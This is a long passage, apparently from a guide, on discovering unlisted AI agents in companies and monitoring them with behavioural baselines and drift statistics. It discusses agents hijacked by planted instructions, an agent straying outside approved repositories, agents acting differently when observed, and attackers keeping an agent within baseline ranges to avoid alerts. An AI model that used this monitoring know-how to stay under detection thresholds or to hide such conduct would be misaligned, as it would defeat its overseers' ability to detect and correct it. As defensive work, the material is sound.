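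The method misses an agent that uses an existing login, as a developer's coding assistant can, because that creates no new grant. It can also miss an agent that works only on local files, which may need no credential at all. In another survey, *Cloud Security Alliance's More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human (2026)*, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, commissioned the survey.

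Credential records produce false positives because calendar tools and nightly backup jobs use the same kinds of accounts and keys as agents do. A service account's entry may not show whether a language model is choosing the actions. A grant can also outlast the agent that used it, and several agents can share one key, so the number of credentials may be higher or lower than the number of agents.

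**Processes on endpoints.** Security software on an endpoint, a device such as a laptop or server, records which programs start, what they launch and which files they open. A coding agent such as Claude Code runs under a recognisable name and starts other programs to search files or run tests. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced the launch of Falcon Guardian, a product for monitoring and controlling agents. The company promised a live inventory of running and dormant agents on Windows and macOS, with the person who deployed each one.

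Endpoint records can reveal an agent that uses a model running on the device itself. They miss agents on personal devices without the monitoring software and agents that run in someone else's cloud. CrowdStrike's product page *Falcon Guardian AIDR* lists discovery across cloud workloads and managed AI platforms as "coming soon". An agent inside approved software runs under that software's name, and a home-made one may look like any other Python script. Software that identifies agents by program name can also wrongly report a coding tool as an active agent when the developer uses it only to complete lines of code or has never opened it.

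Network traffic can reveal an agent that uses a hosted model, because the agent contacts the model provider at every step and the firewall log shows repeated connections to the provider's address. Encryption normally hides the content, but the timing gives some indication of the source, since hundreds of requests at 3 a.m. probably don't come from a person typing. During the day, an employee using a chatbot and a program that sends text for translation can both look like an agent.

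TechRadar's *How to move from AI discovery to AI enforcement*, an opinion piece by the chief marketing officer of the endpoint-security company Morphisec, lists several kinds of AI use that network controls can miss. A local model makes no outbound calls, an assistant inside licensed software produces traffic that looks like the approved vendor's, and a personal device may never connect to the company's network. The piece's claim that command-line agents never cross a network boundary the company controls is too broad, because an agent that runs in the office and uses a hosted model sends traffic out through the firewall.

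Some agents that one source misses may appear in another. The table shows which sources would give a company evidence of the agent in each of these constructed cases.

| Agent | Platform listing | Credentials | Endpoint | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled agent in the company's Copilot Studio | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Coding assistant with a hosted model, on an office laptop under the developer's login | Only with a company account | No | Yes | Yes |
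| The same assistant with a local model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent inside approved sales software | Only if the vendor supplies a list | Sometimes | No | Looks like normal vendor traffic |
| Assistant on an employee's own phone, connected to the work mailbox | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agent on a personal account and device, working on an exported customer list | No | No | No | No |

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

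The overlap between two sources gives a rough idea of how many agents both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose endpoint data show 120 agents, credential logs show 90, and 60 appear in both.

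1. Of the 90 agents in the credential logs, 60 also appear in the endpoint data, which is two-thirds.
2. If the credential logs are a fair sample of all agents, the endpoint data contain about two-thirds of all agents.
3. The 120 agents in the endpoint data are then two-thirds of the total, so the total is 120 × 90 / 60 = 180.
4. The company has seen 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, so about 30 remain unseen.

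With these counts, chance alone gives the result an approximate 95% interval of 161 to 199. The larger problem is that the second step assumes that appearing in one source makes an agent neither more nor less likely to appear in the other.

Some agents are missing from both sources for related reasons. Suppose another 70 run on private laptops under employees' ordinary logins. They don't appear in the endpoint data because the laptops have no monitoring software, and the credential logs attribute their actions to the employees. The true total is now 250, but the three counts haven't changed, so the estimate is still 180. A milder form of this bias occurs whenever agents that are hard to find in one source tend to be hard to find in the other. The agents found in both are then mostly the easy ones, which makes coverage look better than it is.

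Other errors push the estimate up. If endpoint data mostly reveal coding assistants and credential logs mostly reveal hosted agents, the overlap will be small even when each source is nearly complete for its own kind. Failing to match records of the same agent also reduces the overlap. If the company recognised only 40 of the 60 shared agents, it would estimate a total of 120 × 90 / 40 = 270.

A company can reduce these errors by making a separate estimate for each kind of agent. It can also plant a few harmless test agents, including one on an unmanaged laptop, and see which sources detect them. When shared evasion is the main concern, it is safer to treat 180 as a probable minimum than as a best guess.

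### How many unlisted agents companies have

In August 2026, a Fortune 500 customer of CrowdStrike turned on agent discovery and found 18,000 agents active on its endpoints, though it had approved only 300, as Columbus reported in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (2026). CrowdStrike did not name the customer. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened a September keynote with the figure while introducing Falcon Guardian, so it also advertised the product.

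The two totals may be counts of different things. The 18,000 included coding assistants such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, which a company might approve once for thousands of developers. CrowdStrike says customers use Falcon Guardian to choose which types of agent may run. If the 300 approvals were for products or types of agent, with an average of 60 installations each, they would cover all 18,000 agents and none would be unapproved. This remains only a possibility, as CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. The 18,000 also included only agents on endpoints, so the customer may have had many more in the cloud.

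Earlier figures from CrowdStrike show how much a count depends on whether it covers applications or installations. Its software had detected more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on customers' devices and nearly 160 million installations of them, an average of almost 90,000 per application, according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security*.

The TechRadar piece attributes a much smaller figure, about 37 agents per enterprise, to Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report of February 2026. Microsoft's announcement of that report does not include that average. The figure probably comes from a survey for Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), the survey's mean was 36.9 agents per business, and 53% of agents were not actively monitored and secured. The TechRadar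 piece also says that more than half of agents lack oversight or logging, which fits the same survey.

In December 2025, the polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives and managers, 500 in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom, at organisations with at least 250 employees, according to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026). Gravitee multiplied the mean number of agents per organisation by government estimates of 77,000 US and 8,250 UK businesses of that size, which gives about 3.1 million agents. Respondents can report only the agents they know about, so the survey is a poor guide to how many are unlisted.

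Even the monitoring figure is uncertain, because Gravitee (2026) puts the unmonitored share at 47%, not 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares. Gravitee's later figures for five industries range from 42% to 50%, which favours 47%. Gravitee describes these agents as "at risk of going rogue", but an unmonitored agent may be on the inventory and doing what its owner wants.

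Microsoft reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with its low-code and no-code tools, based on usage data for Copilot Studio and Agent Builder from the last 28 days of November 2025. Under its definition of an active agent, a company could count toward the 80% with one agent that ran once. Microsoft also reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work, but that figure comes from a survey it commissioned from Hypothesis Group of more than 1,700 data security professionals, who are not a representative sample of employees. Microsoft sells security and identity products for managing agents.

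Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance address missing inventory entries more directly. In the survey that asked where respondents had found unexpected agents, 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The alliance collected 418 responses online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire.

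The press release's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the figure counts those that found some during the year. An organisation that searches carefully is more likely to answer yes than one that never looks, though the result still shows that unlisted agents are common among the respondents' organisations. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 68% also claimed high visibility into their agents. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half claimed high visibility and had also found an agent they didn't know about.

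The other survey, *Cloud Security Alliance's Securing Autonomous AI Agents (2026)*, is the source of the claim that only 21% of organisations keep a real-time inventory. Strata Identity, which sells identity management, commissioned the survey and reports that more than 285 IT and security professionals took part, with fieldwork in September and October 2025 (Strata Identity, 2026). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, another 32% had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build an inventory within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. (The figures total 102%, presumably because of rounding.) So about half had some kind of list. A list that updates every night would probably be good enough for the invoice agents, which change only when someone upgrades them.

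In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 13% of organisations on average reported extensive shadow AI. This is compatible with the alliance's 82%, because one forgotten agent is enough for an organisation to count towards that figure but is hardly extensive shadow AI. Okta also sells identity management.

These sources variously count installations, agents that executives know about, companies with at least one active agent, and companies that had a surprise during the year, so it makes no sense to average their figures or read them as a trend. CrowdStrike has also told investors, citing unnamed outside research, that there are roughly 90 agents per employee. At that ratio, a firm with 250 employees would have 22,500 agents, about 600 times the mean in Gravitee's survey of firms that size and larger. The evidence supports the conclusion that many organisations have agents missing from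 their inventories, but it does not establish how many agents a typical company has or what share of them nobody approved.

### Discovery first, or enforcement first

Vendors and security specialists disagree about what a company should spend its first budget on. Microsoft argues that observability comes first because a company can't protect what it can't see. In its post on shadow agents, the Cloud Security Alliance argues more specifically that many companies let agents work freely within limits and intervene only in exceptional cases, but can't set limits for agents they don't know about. Token Security, which sells discovery, funded the survey behind that post.

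Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief of the penetration-testing firm Cobalt, also puts discovery first. He told Columbus that a company should begin by identifying its agents and mapping each to its effective permissions. Cobalt has less to gain from this advice than a company that sells agent discovery.

Morphisec's marketing chief argues in TechRadar that most programmes stall after discovery, when a company finds more AI than it expected, lists it in a spreadsheet and stops. He wants controls that apply when an action executes and can block the tool, narrow what it can reach, require approval for a particular action, or terminate the process. His best argument is that these controls don't require anyone to judge intent. If an invoice agent tries to make a payment, the system can refuse whether the cause is a planted instruction or an honest mistake. Astrix, which sells both visibility and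 control, similarly argues that visibility without control leaves the risk in place.

There is some evidence that enforcement is weak. In the Token Security survey, only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks an agent that exceeds its scope, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. The survey doesn't show whether these organisations' discovery work stalled first. Requiring approval is also a form of enforcement. Morphisec's marketing chief lists it among his four options but warns that people may start approving requests without reviewing them.

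His plan for introducing enforcement still relies on discovery. He recommends starting with a few prohibited tools that have approved replacements, watching for two weeks before blocking anything, and naming an owner for every agent before enforcing rules against it. This caution is sensible, because if CrowdStrike's customer had blocked everything except its 300 approved agents on the first day, it could have stopped 17,700 agents, possibly including many tools its developers use every day.

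The disagreement is therefore about how complete the inventory has to be before blocking starts. Waiting for a complete inventory is a mistake because some agents leave no trace in any of the four sources. Some controls need no list of agents. A bank-transfer system can require a person's approval for every large payment, whoever or whatever requests it, and a mail administrator can require approval before any new application gets access to a mailbox. Denying access to unregistered keys by default also works on agents that nobody has found. A company can immediately put these controls on the actions that could do the most damage and continue looking for agents. Rules for a particular agent have to wait until someone knows its purpose and owner.

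Vendors also disagree about where enforcement belongs, and each tends to favour the place where its own product works. Astrix, whose product monitors credentials, calls the identity layer the most reliable place to shut down unauthorised access. Morphisec and CrowdStrike, which protect endpoints, prefer the endpoint. In its September announcement, CrowdStrike called the endpoint the only enforcement point where everything an agent executes is visible.

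By November, CrowdStrike (2026) was arguing that "one control point isn't enough" and had added controls inside agents and on the network. Its new kill switch, which terminates unauthorised agents, worked first at a gateway for AI traffic, and the endpoint version was not yet available. An agent with a local model might send nothing through that gateway, and the switch could not yet stop such an agent even if the company had already found and listed it.

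## How a behavioural baseline is built

Once the invoice agent is on the inventory, the company can build a baseline for it in two ways. A *specified baseline* is a set of written limits on what the agent may do, such as "send no mail". A *learned baseline* summarises what the agent has done in past sessions, such as "reads about 60 records an evening".

A written limit applies from the agent's first day and makes breaches easy to identify, but it covers only conduct that somebody thought to rule out. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues that comprehensive rules take a lot of manual effort to write and still leave gaps. A learned baseline can expose changes that nobody anticipated, such as a tenfold rise in the number of records the agent reads. But it also counts as normal anything the agent did while the company was collecting traces, whether or not the owner authorised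 it.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners uses "baseline" in two senses. It recommends detecting anomalies with "rules or behavioural baselines", where "baseline" means only the learned kind. But it also recommends checking an agent's current objectives against "approved baseline specifications" before the agent acts.

### Origins in intrusion detection

Security researchers worked on learned baselines decades before language models existed. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's activity, such as how often they log in, and raising an alert when new activity departs from it. She assumed that someone who breaks into a system will use it abnormally.

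Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs instead of people. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. Other researchers had already written formal specifications of the operations a program may perform, but Forrest and colleagues traced normal runs instead.

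Their method records which calls come one place after each call, two places after it, and so on. It also works on an agent's tool calls. Suppose the company's only reference trace comes from an agent handling an invoice whose amount did not match the order, so the agent searched the mailbox a second time for an explanation. With a window of three places, that trace yields nine pairs of calls. The table compares two new sessions with that trace.

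| Session | Calls in order | Pairs not in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Search mail, read message, read record, search mail, write report | None |
| The agent emails the supplier | Search mail, read message, read record, send mail, write report | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| The invoice matches the order | Search mail, read message, read record, write report | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The harmless session looks stranger than the one in which the agent broke its limits because the reference contains no invoice that matched. If the company adds one, the harmless session scores zero, while the session with the email still scores 44%.

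To cover enough of the variety in normal behaviour, Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages for sendmail, a mail delivery program, varying features such as length, content and destination. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct database entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. Successful attacks on sendmail stood out, though some only slightly. With sequences of 11 calls, between 0.3% and 5.3% of the sequences in each attack were not in the database.

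A mail settings mistake that made two accounts forward messages to each other in a loop produced 2.3%. The least visible attack produced 0.3%, so any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also have flagged the loop.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that unusual activity is not necessarily harmful. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples, they argued, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks that resemble none of them. Network traffic also varies so much that harmless anomalies are common. Even when a detector correctly flags unusual activity, a person still has to work out what it means.

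If an invoice agent reads twice as many messages as usual, an attacker may have hijacked it, but a price rise at a large supplier or a backlog after a holiday could also explain the increase. A departure from the baseline is a reason to read the agent's trace. To decide whether the agent did anything wrong, an investigator has to compare the trace with the behaviour its owner recorded as sanctioned.

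### Sessions, logs and features

A session is usually the best unit to judge, because it has a start, an end and a task. For the invoice agent, a session is one evening's run, including the calls its sub-agents make. Without those calls, the trace would show the agent starting 14 invoice readers and doing little else.

The baseline then describes many sessions in which one version of one deployment does one type of task. The Leeds and Cork copies have the same instructions, but if Cork's suppliers make more mistakes, its agent will search the mailbox more often. Forrest and colleagues likewise kept a separate database for each program, and expected each one to be specific to the software version, configuration and local patterns of use.

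Liu and colleagues collect traces at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that records each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. A company can therefore trace an agent it buys even if the supplier keeps the agent's prompts and reasoning confidential. The gateway misses any call that doesn't pass through it, so a coding assistant that edits files directly on a laptop needs separate logging on the laptop.

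Features are the properties of a session that the company measures. Each can reveal something different, and each has innocent causes or blind spots.

| Feature | A change worth checking in the invoice agent | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | It sends mail for the first time | A new tool may be part of an approved upgrade |
| Order of calls | It writes the report before reading the order | Several orders may be equally valid |
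| Arguments | It looks up payroll records | Harmless wording varies between runs |
| Data volume | It reads 5,000 records | A supplier may send an unusually long document |
| Destinations | It saves the report outside the company | An approved service can also carry stolen data |
| Duration | It runs for three hours | A slow server has the same effect |
| Cost | Model charges rise tenfold | The provider may have raised its prices |
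| Errors | The ledger refuses 50 of its requests | An outage also causes errors |
| Sub-agents started | It starts 40 readers for 14 invoices | The log must link each sub-agent to its parent |

The order of an agent's tool calls is hard to use in a baseline because some calls are interchangeable. Liu and colleagues describe a clinic agent that looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then calls the tools for the relevant departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it might call orthopaedics before psychiatry or the other way round. Their method finds such calls in past traces and accepts either order, but a call to orthopaedics before the symptom lookup would still count as abnormal.

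Checking the order of calls doesn't catch every fault. The agent could send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department while making its calls in a familiar order, so Liu and colleagues also check whether the content of the calls makes sense together. Forrest and colleagues ignored arguments, which would be a poor choice for most agents, because reading a supplier's invoice and reading the chief executive's mail can be the same tool call with different arguments.

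*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests two groups of features. The first counts the calls to each named tool. The second consists of ten features that don't depend on tool names, such as session length, the variety of tools, the share of calls that write something and the size of the returned data. Counts by name are easier for an analyst to interpret, but they are all zero for a session that uses only new tools.

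An attacker can influence some features more directly than others. Abbasi and colleagues point out that someone who plants instructions in a document also decides how long the document is, and so controls part of the returned data. The attacker can influence which tools a hijacked agent uses only through the agent's response to those instructions. If a baseline relied mainly on data volume, a short planted message might therefore go unnoticed.

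### Reference period and normal range

The reference period is the stretch of past behaviour that the baseline summarises. It has to be long enough to cover the agent's normal range of behaviour, but if the model, prompt or tools changed partway through, the baseline would combine the behaviour of two different agents.

Sessions of different task types also need separate baselines. If the invoice agent makes about 100 calls on an ordinary evening and 600 at month-end, a single range covering both would treat 500 calls on an ordinary evening as normal. The task label should come from the schedule or the system that starts the agent. If the agent chose its own label, a supplier's message could contain a hidden instruction to label the session a month-end run.

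A simple normal range runs from the lowest to the highest value in the reference period. Suppose the company has 30 reference evenings and nothing about the agent or its work changes. The next evening's value is equally likely to take any rank among the 31, so it has a 2 in 31 chance, about 6%, of being a new lowest or highest. If the company tracks nine features that vary independently, at least one will fall outside its range on about 45% of evenings.

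That would be far too many alerts for one small agent. The company can widen the ranges, track fewer features or send an alert only when several features are out of range at once, but each of these also hides smaller changes. An attacker who knows the ranges can stay within them, for example by making the agent copy a few extra records each evening.

The company then stores the baseline with the version of the agent it describes, which is why the Leeds inventory entry pairs baseline 4 with prompt 7. Forrest and colleagues reran their standard messages on each variant of the operating system and mail settings they tried. A company could similarly keep a standard set of old invoices and run every new version of the agent on them.

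The baseline for a new version of an agent should not automatically replace the old one, because any harmful change in that version would then immediately count as normal. The agent's owner should first review the differences and decide whether they are acceptable.

### The invoice agent's baseline

The company published the Leeds agent on 10 March. The company builds the baseline from the 31 evenings up to 9 April, excluding 31 March, when the agent did month-end work. This leaves 30 ordinary sessions. On a typical evening, the agent and its sub-agents handle 14 invoices in 100 tool calls.

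Sixty of those calls read the accounts-payable ledger, about four for each invoice plus a few repeats. Another 25 read email: one to search for the day's invoices, 14 to open them and ten to look for explanations of differences. The agent uses 14 calls to write the report, one line for each invoice. The remaining call usually fails, for example because the model got a tool's name wrong. The baseline combines these figures with limits set by the accounts-payable manager.

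| | Learned from 30 evenings | Specified by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the ledger | 60% of calls | Accounts-payable records only |
| Reading email | 25% of calls | Supplier mailbox only |
| Writing reports | 14% of calls, one line per invoice | Finance department's report folder only |
| Anything else | 1% of calls, mostly failures | No payments and no outgoing mail |
| Total calls | 70 to 140 an evening | Stop the session at 500 |
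| Sub-agents | One per invoice | Invoice readers only |
| Time | Starts at 18:00 and takes up to 20 minutes | No session after 22:00 |

The agent needs both columns because a single payment one evening would hardly change the percentages. The call would fall into the 1% for "anything else", where it would replace or join the usual failed call. A check against the written ban on payments would catch it immediately.

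The learned figures are more useful for detecting changes that break no written limit. If the agent began making 12 ledger lookups per invoice, each call would be permitted, but the total would rise from 100 to more than 200. The increase would be worth investigating, because the cause might be a confusing new ledger screen or an instruction to copy supplier records.

Percentages can mislead when an analyst sees them without the counts. If the agent opens 100 extra messages one evening, the share of calls that read email rises from 25% to about 63%, and the ledger's share falls from 60% to 30%. The agent appears to have stopped checking half its invoices, although it made its usual 60 ledger calls. Counts per invoice avoid this problem and also stay steady when 28 invoices arrive in an evening instead of 14.

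### Natural variation between identical runs

Forrest and colleagues expected their method to suit many programs because a program's code rarely changes and its system calls occur at fixed places in that code. An agent has no fixed sequence of steps, so its baseline depends on how regularly it behaves in practice.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this with 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. Each of six models attempted every task ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences came from the models. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, the default randomness setting for most providers.

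To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the tool names one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed ÷ number of calls in the longer run)

The invoice agent made five calls in a session with a second mail search and four in a session without one. The sessions differ by one call, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. In Yagubyan's tests, the average similarity was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90). GPT-4.1-mini was the most consistent model at 0.92, and Llama 3.3 70B was the least consistent at 0.71.

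Arguments varied more. For each step, Yagubyan divided the number of argument settings that two runs shared by the number of distinct settings in either run, and the average was 0.69. This measure is strict, so the average overstates how often the meaning of a call changed. If the agent searches for the same supplier's mail over the last 60 days in one run and the last 90 in another, the runs share one of three distinct settings and score only 0.33. "Alice" and "alice" count as different even if the tool ignores capital letters, and a step scores zero when the runs use different tools.

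Agents behaved less consistently when requests were vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The similarity of tool sequences was 0.89 on other tasks but 0.79 on vague ones, and argument consistency fell from 0.72 to 0.52. Owners may therefore be able to make an agent more predictable, and its baseline narrower, by rewriting vague instructions.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) also found that identical requests led to different steps. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions came from HotpotQA and require facts from several articles. Ten runs of a question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions on average. On a second test with 50 programming tasks, average run length differed about eightfold between models. That difference is a strong reason to build a new baseline whenever an agent moves to another model,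 even if its prompt and tools stay the same.

This variation limits how small a change a company can detect. If ordinary runs of an agent have an average similarity of 0.87, a new run that scores 0.85 against them is unremarkable. A rule that required an exact match with one reference trace would raise false alerts on many days. A small shift may still become visible across many sessions, once the random differences average out.

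Yagubyan recommends comparing only the first two calls of each run with a reference trace, because 60% of the differences between runs began there. This is weak support for such a short check. Even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so the first two made up most of a typical run. The check would also miss the invoice agent's email to a supplier, which was its fourth call. Differences between ordinary runs are also a poor guide to where misconduct will appear.

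Yagubyan also found that groups of runs with more regular tool sequences completed 90% of tasks correctly, compared with 61% for the less regular ones, while the regularity of arguments made no significant difference. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That may be true of an agent working normally, but these agents were not under attack. A hijacked invoice agent could use its normal report tool and change only the destination argument.

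The models in Yagubyan's study date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may vary more or less. A company can measure how much its own agent varies by giving the Leeds test copy the same 14 invoices ten times, with the mailbox and ledger frozen. Any differences between runs then come from the agent, and extra variation on live evenings probably comes from the work. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. In Yagubyan's study, similarity scores from two halves of the runs had a moderate correlation of 0.66.

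### Agents that are hard to baseline

A new agent's first weeks may be the riskiest because it has no history and nobody knows how it will behave. The company can apply written limits immediately and build a temporary baseline from test cases. For the invoice agent, the test cases might include duplicate invoices, foreign currencies and unreadable attachments. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded normal behaviour both by exercising as many normal uses of a program as possible and by tracing it in live use.

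Test cases cover only the situations someone thought of, so the company should replace the temporary baseline once it has enough live sessions. Until then, it can give a new agent access and independence in stages, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. A baseline is also misleading if the agent behaves differently when someone is observing it.

A rare but legitimate task causes a different problem, because there are few runs to build a baseline from. After six months, the company has only six month-end runs of the invoice agent. If it uses the lowest and highest values from those runs as the normal range for a feature, the next ordinary month-end has a 2 in 7 chance (29%) of falling outside it. The company could get more examples by running the test copy on older month-ends, if it kept the old mailbox and ledger data. Otherwise, it can set wide limits and have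 someone read the trace, which takes little time once a month. It should not turn the alerts off for that evening, because an attacker could wait until then to act.

A general-purpose assistant may have no narrow range of normal behaviour. If a manager's assistant answers mail, books travel, edits spreadsheets and researches competitors in a different mix each day, almost any combination of tools would fit its history. Forrest and colleagues noted the extreme case, in which every possible sequence is normal and the method can never find an anomaly.

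Splitting the assistant's work into task types helps with common tasks, such as booking travel, but leaves many types with only one or two traces. For those, the company has to rely on limits that apply to every task, such as requiring approval for purchases above £200 or for files sent to a new outside address. These limits would stop some serious harm, but they would not reveal an assistant that read confidential files and put their contents in a report to its own user.

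The learned part of a baseline is most dangerous when the agent was already misbehaving during the reference period. Indexer, the search agent in Snyk's lesson, began to go outside its approved repositories. If its owner had built a baseline after that, going outside them would have counted as normal, and a repaired Indexer might have triggered the alert. Collecting more traces doesn't necessarily help. In Liu and colleagues' method, new traces can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones, so an unwanted pattern stays until someone deletes the bad trace and rebuilds the baseline.

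The owner should therefore compare the reference sessions with the agent's sanctioned behaviour before accepting the baseline. Software can check every session against the written limits, and a person can read a sample for problems that the limits don't cover. A sample may easily miss occasional misconduct. If the invoice agent misbehaved on two of the 30 evenings and the manager read ten evenings at random, there would be a 44% chance of missing both.

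Comparing the Leeds agent with its twin in Cork is another useful check. If a planted message in the Leeds mailbox had changed that agent's behaviour before the reference period began, the Cork agent would probably still behave normally. But a fault in the instructions both offices share would affect both agents, so the comparison would show no difference.

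## Measuring drift over time

Suppose that by June the Leeds invoice agent's tool calls no longer match its baseline. Reading the ledger has fallen from 60% of calls to 50%, writing reports has risen from 14% to 15%, and "anything else", which used to mean an occasional failed call, has risen from 1% to 10%. Reading email still makes up 25%. If the new mix lasts, the agent has drifted, but the percentages don't show why or whether it matters.

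### Possible causes

The examples below assume that the agent also keeps notes from one evening to the next.

| Cause | Example in the invoice agent | Can version records rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | Suppliers switch to scanned invoices, which the agent often fails to open | No |
| New model or prompt | A new model often gets a tool's name wrong | Yes, if the record gives the exact release and prompt |
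| New or altered tools | A ledger update renames a field, and lookups fail | Only if the company records tool versions |
| Accumulated memory | An old note sends the agent to a folder that no longer exists | No |
| Shifted goal | The agent spends its time looking for missing invoices instead of matching the ones it has | No |
| Compromise | A planted message makes the agent try to open payroll records | No |

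The version history is the easiest thing to check. If the agent has had the same model release, prompt and tools since March, the company can rule those out as causes. It can't do so if the provider updates the model while keeping the same general name, or if another team changes the ledger without recording the change. A version change around the time the drift began is only a possible cause, since a new prompt may go live in the same week as a new supplier.

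Replaying old work can separate most of the other causes:

1. Run the standard set of old invoices through the test copy, using the current tools and an empty memory. If the calls differ from those in earlier replays, the model, prompt or tools have changed, whatever the record shows.
2. Repeat the replay with a copy of the live agent's notes. A difference that appears only now comes from the notes.
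3. If both replays look normal, the cause probably lies in the new invoices and messages. Someone then has to read recent traces to see whether the work has changed or a message contains planted instructions.

Each replay needs several runs, because an agent's steps vary even when nothing has changed.

Goal drift is hard to establish because nobody can observe a goal directly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no agreed criterion for it. An agent may change what it works on because it is adapting its priorities to new intelligence, or because it has drifted into pursuing a wrong interpretation of its orders. To judge whether the invoice agent has drifted, its owner has to compare the new behaviour with the purpose recorded in the inventory.

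A single drift score also can't show what kind of failure occurred, as *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues. The paper distinguishes an agent that has lost its goal from one that still has the goal but applies it to the wrong object. Repeating the instructions might help an invoice agent that has stopped reporting differences, but probably not one that reports them against the wrong orders.

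A compromise may barely affect the weekly figures. In the usual hijacked run, according to *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), the agent makes some ordinary calls, reads a tool result that contains a planted instruction, and then acts for the attacker. In some runs it takes only one or two steps for the attacker before returning to its task. The Leeds agent makes about 700 calls a week, so two hijacked calls would move the weekly shares by less than 0.3 of a percentage point. Drift statistics can reveal a compromise that persists, but to catch a hijack that lasts a single evening, the company has to check that evening's trace.

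### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) reduces a change in the mix of calls to one number. For each category, p is the share in the baseline and q is the share now:

PSI = sum over all categories of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The calculation for the invoice agent is as follows.

| Category | p | q | q − p | ln(q / p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
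| Reading the ledger | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.182 | 0.018 |
| Reading email | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing reports | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.001 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.303 | 0.207 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | **0.226** |

The index is about 0.23, and 92% of it comes from the rare category, because the logarithm depends on relative change and that category's share rose tenfold from 1%. If ten percentage points had moved from reading the ledger to reading email instead, the index would be only 0.05. No product can be negative, because q − p and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one category never cancels a fall in another.

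This weighting is useful for security, since unfamiliar behaviour often starts in a rare category, but it makes the index unreliable when there are few calls. If each of an evening's 100 calls independently has a 1% chance of being an "other" call, there is a 37% chance that the evening has none, which makes q zero and the index infinite. Pooling a week's calls nearly always avoids this problem, and so does adding a small amount to every count.

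As a rule of thumb, many analysts treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift, though some put the upper limit at 0.2. The invoice agent's 0.23 is therefore a moderate shift under one version and a large one under the other. The choice of categories matters even more. If the company had put reports and "anything else" in one category, that category's share would have risen from 15% to 25% and the index would have been 0.07, which counts as stable. The company can set a better cut-off from the agent's own history by calculating the index for each week in which it knows nothing changed, then investigating later values well above the range for those weeks.

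The index doesn't measure call volume. If the agent made twice as many calls of every kind, the index would be zero, so the company has to track the number of calls per invoice separately.

Rath (2026) argues in *Agent Drift* that methods such as PSI, which come from monitoring ordinary machine-learning models, suit agents poorly because correct answers are often unavailable and behaviour has many dimensions. The point about correct answers doesn't apply to PSI, which only compares two sets of shares. The other objection is fair, because an index for tool names would show no change if the agent began saving its reports to a different destination. The company therefore needs a separate index for each feature it cares about.

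### Adding up small changes

Now suppose that the share of "other" calls rises slowly, reaching 4% after five weeks. If the extra calls replace ledger lookups, the PSI against the baseline is still only 0.04. A cumulative-sum test, often shortened to CUSUM, can detect such a rise earlier by adding up small excesses from week to week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

In this formula, x(t) is the share in week t, μ is the baseline share, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero, and the company raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen limit. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of weeks with low shares doesn't hide a later rise.

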